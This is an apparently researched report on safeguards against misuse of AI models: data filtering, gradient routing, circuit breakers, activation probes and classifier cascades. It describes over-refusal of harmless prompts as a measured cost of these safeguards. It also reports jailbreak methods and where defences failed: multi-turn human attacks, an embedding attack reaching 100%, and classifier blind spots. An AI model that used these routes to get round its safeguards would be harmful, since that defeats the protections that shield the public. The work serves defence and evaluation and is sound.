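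Gradient routing handles unlabelled dangerous texts better than filtering does. If a filter misses a virology paper, the whole model learns from it. With gradient routing, once a region of the model has begun to specialise in virology, the unlabelled paper tends to change that region most, so deleting the region also removes much of what the model learned from the paper.

Shilov and colleagues improved the method in a version called selective gradient masking. Training on texts about the target subject changes only the reserved weights, and the model is trained on harmless texts with those weights switched off so that it learns to work without them. The team removed biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring it took 92 million tokens of further training, as many as with their strictest filter and seven times as many as with RMU. The model needed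 about 6% more computing to learn everything else equally well.

Roland and colleagues, at AE Studio and Anthropic, built a version called GRAM that adds a separate module to the network for each subject. They used modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. The developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run yields 16 configurations, whereas filtering would require training a separate model for each. A vetted virology laboratory could use the model with the virology module on, and the public could use it with that module off.

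When every text was correctly labelled, GRAM removed a subject about as well as filtering did. When the researchers withheld half the labels, the filtered model did as well on the subjects it was supposed to lack as an ordinary model given 85% of the training. The GRAM model did as well as an ordinary model given 60%. Both figures are high, so incomplete labelling substantially weakens both methods.

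The test of GRAM's resistance to fine-tuning was also mild. The simulated attacker had about half a million tokens, compared with the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says the experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not their performance on real tasks. Anthropic has not used GRAM in a production model and is not sure it ever will.

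Moving knowledge that a model already has is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports an attempt with a mixture-of-experts model, which is divided into many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The researchers trained hazardous biology into new experts and then deleted them. Knowledge worth between 30.5 and 36.6 points on the WMDP biology benchmark remained in the rest of the network until a separate cleanup step removed it.

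### Can a user or the model itself fill the gap?

A user can give the model the information it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with another model's help and gave the filtered models, with each question, the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The models did well, but those that also had circuit breakers resisted answering. No combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

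O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document can also read it, so the model adds little. This is convincing for their test, where a non-expert could pick the answer out of the summary, but less so for a long project, where the model might help by combining dozens of papers or working out why an experiment failed. The same weakness could be useful in a hosted model, because the company could connect the model to a database of sensitive papers only for verified researchers.

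A model might also work out the missing knowledge from what it does know. The protein experiment gives a rough idea of how much it could recover this way. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the one trained without viral proteins improved on viral mutations about 36% as much as the unfiltered one did, although the uncertainty is large (13% to 60%).

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size in all three of the 2026 series, which favours filtering. But the largest of these models had only 5 billion parameters, and none of the tests let a model reason about a problem for hours, as the most capable models can. It is unresolved whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Models can probably reconstruct general principles more easily than facts recorded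 in only a few specialised papers. But O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, expects that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve", and wants developers to invest in models that cannot reason about a dangerous subject even when a user supplies the information.

### The cost to science, and the problem of cyber skill

Filters also remove harmless material. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the word list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. General benchmarks may not show such losses, because they contain few questions that a virologist would ask. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from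 its training data, which makes the model less useful for designing vaccines against those viruses.

Finer filters reduce this harm. Rathi and Radford's word-level filter did less harm to the model's knowledge of biology than document removal did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. Some people need the dangerous knowledge itself, so Li and colleagues proposed keeping two versions of a model, an unlearned one for the public and a complete one for approved researchers. GRAM would make keeping both versions cheaper, but someone would still have to decide who gets the complete one.

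Cyber skill is a harder case because the ability to attack software overlaps so much with the ability to write and repair it. Li and colleagues warned that unlearning cyber skill could hurt defenders as much as attackers. The GRAM experiment isolated "cybersecurity" in a module, but that module learned from research papers, while ordinary program code went into the shared part of the network. Deleting the module removed knowledge of the literature, and the experiment did not test whether the model could still find a flaw in a program.

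Filtering training data works best on precise facts found in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such knowledge with general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, which filtering has not reliably suppressed. Bengio and colleagues likewise conclude that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Finding security flaws seems to depend heavily on reasoning about code. GPT-6 Astra found flaws that nobody had reported, so its training data contained no descriptions of them to filter out. A developer could remove collections of known attacks, but a model that programs well would probably keep much of its ability to find flaws.

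### Why this matters most for open-weight models

When a company hosts its model and has other safeguards, the model's lack of dangerous knowledge mainly protects against jailbreaks that get past all of them. In an open-weight model, that lack of knowledge is one of the few technical barriers left. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a post about the study, argues that refusal training and input filters can plausibly protect a model only behind an interface that the developer monitors.

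The filtering is also easiest for an attacker to reverse in open-weight models. A novice may lack the texts and the skill to fine-tune a model, but once one capable person has restored the knowledge and published the altered weights, novices need only download them.

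## How does a circuit breaker inside the model work?

If a model still has dangerous knowledge, its developer can train it to break down when it starts to put that knowledge into words. The best-known method is representation rerouting, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. In their tests it cut the success rate of attacks by about 90%, although they had not trained the models on those attacks. Later testers got past it much more often, especially when they could talk with the model over several turns. There is little public evidence that the largest developers use it.

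### Many prompts, one internal state

A new jailbreak may get past both refusal training and adversarial training, and little then stops the model from completing the answer. Zou and colleagues therefore target the internal state that produces the harmful text. Thousands of different prompts might lead a model to the same text, but they argue that this state is independent of the attack used to reach it. If training disrupts the state, developers don't have to anticipate the prompt. The attacker's task also becomes harder because the model writes one token at a time and the circuit breaker can trip at any point, so a jailbreak has to keep working until the answer is complete.

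The argument assumes that harmful answers on a subject look similar inside the model however the user obtained them. A developer using this method doesn't need a list of possible attacks, but does need a good collection of harmful answers that covers the kinds of harm to be stopped.

### The training procedure

The method uses a "circuit breaker set" of harmful text and a "retain set" of text that the model should go on processing as before. Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers for the circuit breaker set, and removed any that closely resembled their test questions. The retain set contained ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous.

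If a model already refuses well, a harmful request in the training text may put it into a refusing state, so the training would disrupt the wrong activations. For Llama-3, the team therefore deleted harmful requests and kept the answers, which put the model in the state it would be in after a successful jailbreak. This reduced the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%. The team also added refusals to the retain set. Without these refusals, the rate fell further, to 0.6%, but the model's general performance got worse.

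Training begins with two identical copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference, and the other changes. At each step, the algorithm runs a batch of harmful text and a batch of harmless text through both copies and compares their activations:

rerouting loss: L_s = ReLU(cos(rep_M(x_s), rep_cb(x_s)))

retain loss: L_r = ‖rep_M(x_r) − rep_cb(x_r)‖₂

total loss: L = c_s · L_s + c_r · L_r

Here x_s is harmful text, x_r is harmless text, rep_M is the frozen copy's activations and rep_cb is the changing copy's activations. "cos" is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero.

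Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the frozen model's activation on a harmful sentence is (3, 4), which has length 5. At the start of training, the other copy has the same activation:

- At (3, 4), the similarity is (3·3 + 4·4)/(5·5) = 1, so the penalty is at its maximum.
- At (5, 0), it is (3·5 + 4·0)/(5·5) = 0.6, so the penalty is smaller.
- At (4, −3), it is (3·4 − 4·3)/(5·5) = 0, and the penalty vanishes.
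- At (−3, −4), it is −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so training gains nothing by pushing the activation further than a right angle.

Doubling the activation to (6, 8) would not help, because its direction would stay the same. The later layers learned to work with that direction, so an activation at right angles to it gives them little to continue the harmful answer with.

The retain loss measures how far an activation moves, not how much its direction changes. If the activation on a harmless sentence moved from (3, 4) to (4, −3), the loss would be √(1² + 7²), or about 7.1. If it stayed at (3, 4), the loss would be zero.

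The coefficients c_s and c_r weight the rerouting loss and the retention loss, respectively. At step t of T, c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = α·t/2T, where α is a constant. For Llama-3, α was 10 and T was 150, so c_s starts at about 10 and c_r at about 0. They reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and both end at 5. Training therefore mostly disrupts the harmful states at first, then gives more weight to keeping everything else intact.

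The team applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained only small sets of weights added to the first part of the network. Training took 20 minutes on one AI chip. The finished model needs no extra computing to answer a question.

RMU, the unlearning method, pushes activations towards a random direction, whereas rerouting allows any direction at right angles to the original. When the team tried RMU's loss on Llama-3, training failed to converge. On Mistral, losses with random directions blocked more attacks but damaged the model's other abilities more.

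### What the user sees

In ordinary use, a model like Llama-3 still politely refuses a dangerous request, because the retain set preserved its refusals. If a jailbreak gets past the refusal, the model typically begins a harmful answer and then switches to meaningless text before it reveals anything useful.

The breakdown sometimes begins before the model writes anything. When Zou and colleagues supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, Llama-3's activations changed sharply from layer 10 onwards while it was still processing those words. In many cases the activations also became much larger, although the training was not designed to cause this. A company could use a probe to detect these changes, stop the output and show the user a clear message instead of nonsense.

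### Results against attacks on text

The team tested Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open-weight models, on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A classifier judged whether each attack succeeded, and the team checked its judgements by hand. The row for rewritten prompts shows an average over four attacks, and the row for direct changes to the model's internal numbers shows an average over two.

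| Type of attack | Mistral before | Mistral after | Llama-3 before | Llama-3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain harmful request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Prompt rewritten by people or programs | 81.5% | 11.9% | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Request translated into other languages | 34.1% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Prompt optimised with access to the weights | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
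| Direct changes to the model's internal numbers | 82.9% | 11.0% | 85.8% | 9.2% |

Across all ten tests, the average success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3. A comparison with adversarial training gives the strongest support for the claim that the defence works regardless of the type of attack. Other researchers had trained a version of Mistral to resist the attack that optimises prompts using the weights. That version resisted this attack slightly better than the rerouted model did (7.8% against 11.2%), but one of the program-written attacks succeeded against it 68.7% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the rerouted model.

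The independence was incomplete because the team used sample attacks to choose some training settings. The researchers also trained separate models on each of six categories of harm, and each model best resisted requests in its own category or similar ones. Training on a broad category of harmful and illegal activities carried over to other categories better than training on cybercrime did. A developer that wanted a circuit breaker for biological weapons would therefore probably need many realistic examples of dangerous biological help, which are risky to write and store.

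General ability fell only slightly, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and MT-Bench, which grades answers in conversations out of ten.

| | Mistral before | Mistral after | Llama-3 before | Llama-3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.1% | 58.9% | 65.6% | 65.0% |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

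Scores on one test of common-sense reasoning fell by about two points for both models. In a sample of 500 harmless requests from real conversations, Llama-3 refused nearly three times as many as before, but its refusal rate was still well below the 20.6% of Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time.

Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. Attacks on it succeeded 0.8% of the time on average, and it scored slightly higher than the original Llama-3 on MT-Bench. Cygnet gave harmful answers in only one of the ten tests, a direct attack on the numerical form of the input.

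### Images and tool calls

Attackers can also change an image's pixels slightly until a model complies with a harmful request. The team tried this on a model that accepts both text and images, using 133 harmful pairs of image and request. The original model complied in 91.0% of cases, the model with only a written instruction to avoid harmful answers in 96.2%, and the model with rerouting in 14.3%. Rerouting changed scores on two tests of image understanding by half a point or less.

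The team wrote 100 requests for harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email, to test agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. Llama-3 complied with 58% of the requests before rerouting and 8% afterwards. When the team forced it to begin its response with a tool call, it complied with 82% before rerouting and 14% afterwards. Its score on a test of ordinary tool use rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

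These tests used single requests with plainly harmful aims. An agent that spends hours searching software for flaws is much harder to judge, because most of its steps would look the same if it were working for the software's owner. A circuit breaker trained on obvious fraud and harassment may not trigger during such work.

### Rerouting compared with detection

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use a probe to detect harmful states. Zou and colleagues tested this with the same training texts. Their probes checked the activations at every token of the answer, and the system replaced the answer with a refusal if a probe flagged any token as harmful. The researchers set the thresholds so that the probes blocked about as many harmless requests as rerouting did.

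| Average attack success rate, five tests | Mistral | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Simple linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Probe made of a small neural network | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Rerouting | 11.2% | 3.1% |

Rerouting did best on average, but the better probe came fairly close and beat it on two of the five Mistral tests. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because the simulated attackers did not know about them or try to evade them. Even so, the results suggest that much of the benefit comes from checking the model's internal state throughout the answer, regardless of the method.

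A probe is separate from the main model, so a company can retrain it, adjust its threshold or have it alert a human reviewer without changing the model. But anyone who downloads the model can run it without the probe. Rerouting is part of the weights, so every copy keeps it until someone trains it away. On its own, though, it produces no alert, and changing its sensitivity requires more training. A company that hosts its model can use both.

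Recognising harm and deciding to refuse seem to be separate processes, so it also matters which one a probe detects. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which activations at the end of the user's instruction reflected whether the instruction was harmful, while those at a slightly later point reflected whether the model would refuse. A model could therefore recognise a request as harmful and comply anyway. A probe for harmfulness could catch such a case, but one for refusal could miss it.

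### What outside testers found

Gray Swan AI, the security company where the lead researcher and several co-authors worked, published code and models for the method in 2024. An outside team tested them within days. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, the team reports that refusals of harmless prompts rose from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench. The increase was much larger than Zou and colleagues had measured, probably because OR-Bench consists of harmless prompts that look dangerous, while their sample came from everyday conversations. The circuit breaker might therefore block a good deal of a toxicologist's legitimate work while hardly affecting people who use the model for recipes and emails.

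The outside team also found the model moderately vulnerable to attacks that sought a different kind of answer from those in the original evaluation, and highly vulnerable to an attack guided by its activations. One commenter replied that the first of these experiments supported few conclusions. Another group then modified one of the original attacks, which directly alters the numerical form of the input. A few changes raised its success rate to 100%. Zou and colleagues had reported 9.6% for that kind of attack on Llama-3.

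That attack requires the model's weights, so an outsider can't carry it out on a hosted model. But it weakens the idea that the training removed the model's ability to produce harmful text. If a better-designed input can restore the whole answer, the model still has the knowledge and can use it.

Hosted models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks spread over a conversation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), human testers spent 12 days in July and August 2024 trying to get harmful answers from Cygnet. They succeeded on 169 of 240 requests (70.4%) before the circuit breaker tripped, and on another 17 only after it tripped, for a total of 77.5%. Those 17 would have failed on the company's chat site, which ended the conversation as soon as the breaker tripped.

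Zou and colleagues had reported 0% for Cygnet on nearly every automated attack, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the model's standing instructions may have differed. They had also claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations. Still, the gap is too large to attribute mainly to such differences, and people who want to misuse a model can also send it more than one message.

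Multi-turn attacks may get past circuit breakers because of how earlier turns affect the model's internal state. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examines how models represent harmful content in single requests and in longer conversations, and describes one multi-turn attack as highly effective even against circuit breakers. If earlier turns lead a model to treat the subject as harmless, its activations may never enter the region that training disrupted. The method would then fail because the model can produce the same harmful text from more than one internal state, which the method assumes it can't.

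Zou (2024) reported more favourable results in *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, a talk that October. Gray Swan had run a public jailbreaking competition with 25 models. Participants broke all the models other than Cygnet within about an hour, but some Cygnet models remained unbroken after a month. Zou described the successful attacks on one Cygnet model as borderline, since participants had largely got it to repeat harmful information they had supplied themselves. These results need not contradict the 70.4%, because the versions, requests and standards for success may all have been different. But the independent test deserves more weight, because Gray Swan both ran the competition and developed the models that did best. Zou conceded that someone with access to the weights could probably defeat the method, and that it probably would not withstand fine-tuning.

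### Teaching the breaker to tell similar texts apart

In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to make circuit breakers stop multi-turn attacks without blocking so many harmless questions. They first added harmful multi-turn conversations to the circuit breaker set and trained three models with ordinary rerouting. Attacks succeeded much less often, but the models refused far more harmless prompts.

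Lu and colleagues traced the problem to questions such as how a drug harms the body. The model's activations for these questions are close to those for dangerous questions about the same drug, so rerouting disrupts both. X-Boundary adds a third loss to push the two groups apart. It penalises the model when its activations for a harmless but sensitive answer point in a similar direction to those for a refusal. The researchers use refusals because rerouted harmful activations tend to end up near them. With the groups further apart, training can disrupt the harmful activations with less effect on the harmless ones.

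The table shows success rates for one of the three multi-turn attacks they tried, and refusals of harmless prompts on OR-Bench.

| | Attacks: original | Attacks: rerouting | Attacks: X-Boundary | Refusals: original | Refusals: rerouting | Refusals: X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 58.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% | 8.0% | 36.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0% | 15.5% | 17.5% | 1.7% | 34.0% | 5.3% |
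| Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | 4.3% | 55.0% | 10.3% |

On Llama-3, X-Boundary kept all the protection and removed the extra refusals on one set of harmless prompts. It removed only some of them on another set, where refusals rose from 13.7% to 52.0% with rerouting and to 28.7% with X-Boundary.

Lu and colleagues point out that high refusal rates also make a defence look better than it is, because a model that refuses more of everything will refuse more attacks. X-Boundary shows that the protection against these attacks did not depend on refusing so many harmless questions. But the attacks were already known, the training data included multi-turn conversations, and about one attack in six still succeeded. Human testers who adapt to the model's answers would probably succeed more often.

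The study also compared rerouting with ordinary refusal training on the same conversations. Rerouting stopped more attacks on two of the three models. On Llama-3, the two methods gave similar protection, and refusal training blocked fewer harmless prompts on OR-Bench. So some of the apparent effect of acting on internal states may come from suitable training data.

### Combining it with other safeguards

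Circuit breakers seem to work well with pre-training data filtering, because each helps where the other is weak. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breakers to filtered models made them more resistant to prompts containing worked examples and to attacks on activations, but helped little, if at all, against fine-tuning.

Researchers are still looking for protection that lasts through further training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method meant to preserve the refusal-related structure a model already has, whereas circuit breakers push harmful states further away. This could help a company that wants to keep its own models safe when fine-tuning them, but an attacker could use another fine-tuning method.

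It is hard to tell which defences work best because studies have used different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test and applies nine tampering attacks to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences.

### Do frontier developers use it?

In February 2025, xAI (2025), which develops the Grok models, published a draft risk framework that listed circuit breakers among safeguards it "may potentially utilize" and cited the paper by Zou and colleagues. The framework that xAI (2025) published in August listed refusal training, standing instructions to the model, and filters on requests and answers, but not circuit breakers. The framework that xAI (2026) put into force on 30 June 2026 lists the same three kinds of safeguard.

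xAI may still have used the method, since both later documents also refer to a broad variety of techniques, and other companies may use it without saying so. But developers have reasons to hesitate. In published tests, rerouting blocked many harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and the models tested were far smaller than today's leading ones.

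## How do classifiers block dangerous requests and answers?

Developers can also leave a model unchanged and add classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic has published tests of two generations of such a system. In automated tests, the first generation reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but a participant in a week-long public challenge still found a universal jailbreak. The second generation, from January 2026, needs much less compute, and testers spent over 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. Still, dangerous requests are so rare that most flags are probably false, and a classifier that reads one conversation at a time can miss a harmful project split into innocent-looking requests across many conversations.

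### One exchange, from request to answer

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a user asks how a nerve agent affects the body, for example, a probe turns the model's activations into a running danger score as the model begins to write. For about 94.5% of traffic, the score stays low enough that the system does nothing more.

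If the score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a small language model that reads the question and the answer so far. The system then averages the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight. If the average is high, the answer stops, perhaps in mid-sentence. Otherwise the answer continues, and the user probably notices nothing.

A classifier can block an answer that has already begun, unlike a refusal, which the model writes itself. The system can also pass the request to a less capable model, so a medical student with an innocent question still gets some help. This choice matters more when a widely used model runs behind classifiers, as Claude Fable 5 did on its release in 2026. For severe cases, the Frontier Model Forum also lists referral to law enforcement.

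### From written rules to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first generation of these classifiers. The method starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. The published example, on chemical weapons, blocks content about obtaining restricted chemicals, producing them and turning them into weapons. It allows school chemistry and the safe storage of household products. It also allows phishing and counterfeiting, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content.

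Language models then write the training examples. A helpful-only model produces requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes accidental refusals. The team multiplies the examples by automatically translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also has a model invent new attacks, and adds harmless material from contractors so that the classifier learns to recognize ordinary use.

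A developer who discovers a new kind of dangerous request can edit the list, generate more examples and retrain the classifier. But artificial examples may differ from real ones. Chen and colleagues suspected this problem in their filtering experiment. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, classifiers generally caught more attacks when they were larger or were trained on more data or more kinds of rewriting.

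### Stopping an answer midway

The first generation used two classifiers. The input classifier checked the request before the model answered. It also blocked attempts to set up a code with the model, because the output classifier checked only the answer and might not have detected dangerous content in coded text.

The output classifier gives a new score after every token, so the user can read the answer as the model writes it. This makes training harder, because the examples have one label for the whole answer and the classifier has to judge from the beginning alone. The training loss is

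L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over every position t

Here y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p_t is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. This second penalty keeps training from distorting the underlying language model too much.

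Late in training, p_t is the highest score so far instead of the latest one. Suppose the scores after four tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.8. In use, the classifier would stop the answer at the third token, so the later 0.3 would make no difference. Training on the maximum reflects this, but then only the highest-scoring token affects the weights, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore start with the individual scores and shift gradually to the maximum.

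An answer might still reveal something dangerous before the system stops it. The team checked this on 10,000 answers to attempted jailbreaks. The system blocked 96.7% of them, but in 117 cases (about 1.2%) the text the user would already have seen was harmful.

### Over 3,000 hours of attacks on a prototype

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. A language model scored each answer against a checklist, and an answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a helpful-only model's answers. The team's best estimate of the total effort was 4,720 hours. The figure "over 3,000" comes from the lower end of the estimate's 90% interval, 3,242 hours.

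The model did not answer all ten questions in any of the 113 reports, though it answered more than six in nine of them. When the team counted only answers as detailed as the helpful-only model's, no report had more than five. One report at first seemed to show a universal jailbreak, but this was due to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

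The prototype was also far too strict for a commercial product, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The refusal and computing figures usually quoted for the first generation come from a later version, which covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers and a longer permitted list. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, this version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. It needed 23.7% more computing than the unguarded model. The drop in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% also comes from this version, but it was measured with automatically generated attacks, not with the 3,000 hours of human attempts made on the prototype.

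How often the system refuses depends on the subject, and refusals were more noticeable for people asking about chemistry. When the team applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, the system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

In a separate comparison, Sharma and colleagues measured how often the model gave harmful answers to a sample of the participants' prompts, with and without classifiers. The helpful-only model did so about 16% of the time, and the version with refusal training about 14%. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. The helpful-only model's rate was probably low because participants had changed the meaning of many requests while trying to get them past the classifiers.

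### Does a partial jailbreak matter?

Simon Willison, a blogger, was disappointed that the contest asked for a single universal jailbreak. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap.

Sharma and colleagues defend their focus on universal jailbreaks with a simple model of a project in which every step has to succeed. They assume that a person completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. They also suppose, based on their most successful participant, that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest. The attacker's average chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, the chance of success falls from about 8% with full detail on every step (0.95⁵⁰) to about two in a million for this attacker (0.77⁵⁰).

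The result depends heavily on the number of steps. A skilled person who needs help with only three steps would succeed 46% of the time with the guarded model and 86% with the unguarded one. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody gets a second attempt, but real people can often notice a mistake and ask again. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for attackers who already know most of what they need.

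### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts, spending roughly 3,700 hours in total. Four participants got answers to all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

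Two conditions made the challenge easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a real product it could have investigated repeated attempts and fixed the weakness. But real attackers would have more than a week, and they wouldn't report what they found. The challenge suggests that the classifiers make a universal jailbreak hard to find, but that a determined group could still find one.

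### Reading both sides of the exchange

Anthropic later rebuilt the first-generation design and paid people to attack it again. The attackers found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities". Cunningham and colleagues use this term for attacks that get detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, where "detailed" means at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answers. Four of the 13 attacks worked on all eight questions, and those four took an average of 27 hours to find. A common weakness was that one classifier examined only the request and the other only the answer, and some answers look harmless to a classifier that hasn't read the request.

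Such attacks also make the model less capable. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore receive bad advice. But because one attack lowered the score much less than the other, attackers may be able to find others that lower it even less.

The team replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which scores the request and the answer together as the answer appears. They tested it without a separate output classifier. Attackers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design, less than half the rate. One of the two was universal and took 100 hours to find. The new design needed 50% more computing than the old one because it used a larger model to read the answers.

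### Why a cascade is cheap

A cascade runs a classifier that needs little compute on every exchange, and a more compute-intensive one only on the exchanges that the first finds suspicious. If the first stage uses 1% as much compute as the full classifier and escalates 1.5% of traffic, the cascade uses 1% + 1.5% = 2.5% of the compute needed to run the full classifier on everything.

In Anthropic's first cascade, both stages were language models. The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the cascade used about 43% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything (33% + 10%). The first stage accounted for more than three quarters of that, so escalating fewer exchanges would have saved little. It was better to find a first stage that needed less compute, and probes provided one.

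If a probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, total compute falls to about 5.5%, or one eighteenth, of what it would take to run that classifier on all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report a reduction of about 40 times compared with the earlier exchange classifier. The cascade explains only part of that reduction, and the rest comes from a newer classifier and more efficient software.

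The first stage of a cascade can raise many false alarms, because they use extra computing but don't inconvenience the user unless the second stage also flags the exchange. But the second stage can't catch a dangerous exchange that the first stage misses. If the first stage escalates 98% of dangerous exchanges and the second blocks 97% of those, the system stops about 95%. OpenAI has also used a two-stage system, as Cunningham and colleagues note, but its first stage checks whether the subject is biology, while Anthropic's checks for attempted jailbreaks.

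### How the probe works

Anthropic's probe is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p_t = σ(w · a_t + b)

Here a_t is the list of activations from all the model's layers at token t, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that running this probe on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe uses activations that the model has already computed, while a separate classifier has to process the whole conversation again. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with Claude averaged about 19,000 tokens of input.

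Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. The first was to average the sums over 16 tokens before turning them into a probability. A sum above zero means that harm is more likely than not. If one token has a sum of 8 and the other 15 each have a sum of −2, the average is (8 − 30)/16, or about −1.4, so a single odd word doesn't trigger an alarm, whereas 16 tokens in a row with sums of 2 would.

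The second change gives the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. A harmless answer and a dangerous one may share the same harmless opening. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that opening a low score in the dangerous answer, which would push the score towards 50% even though the text is harmless. With the new weighting, the probe can give the opening a low score and raise it when the danger appears. The weighting also heavily penalises a high score anywhere in a harmless answer, which is appropriate because one high score can end the answer.

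Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it, slightly more than against a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. The two worked better together than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

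### How much better is the 2026 system?

The table shows the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared. Computing is relative to the rebuilt first generation.

| System | Computing | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
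| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, defined as one that answered all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. An attack that answered only seven questions would not have counted.

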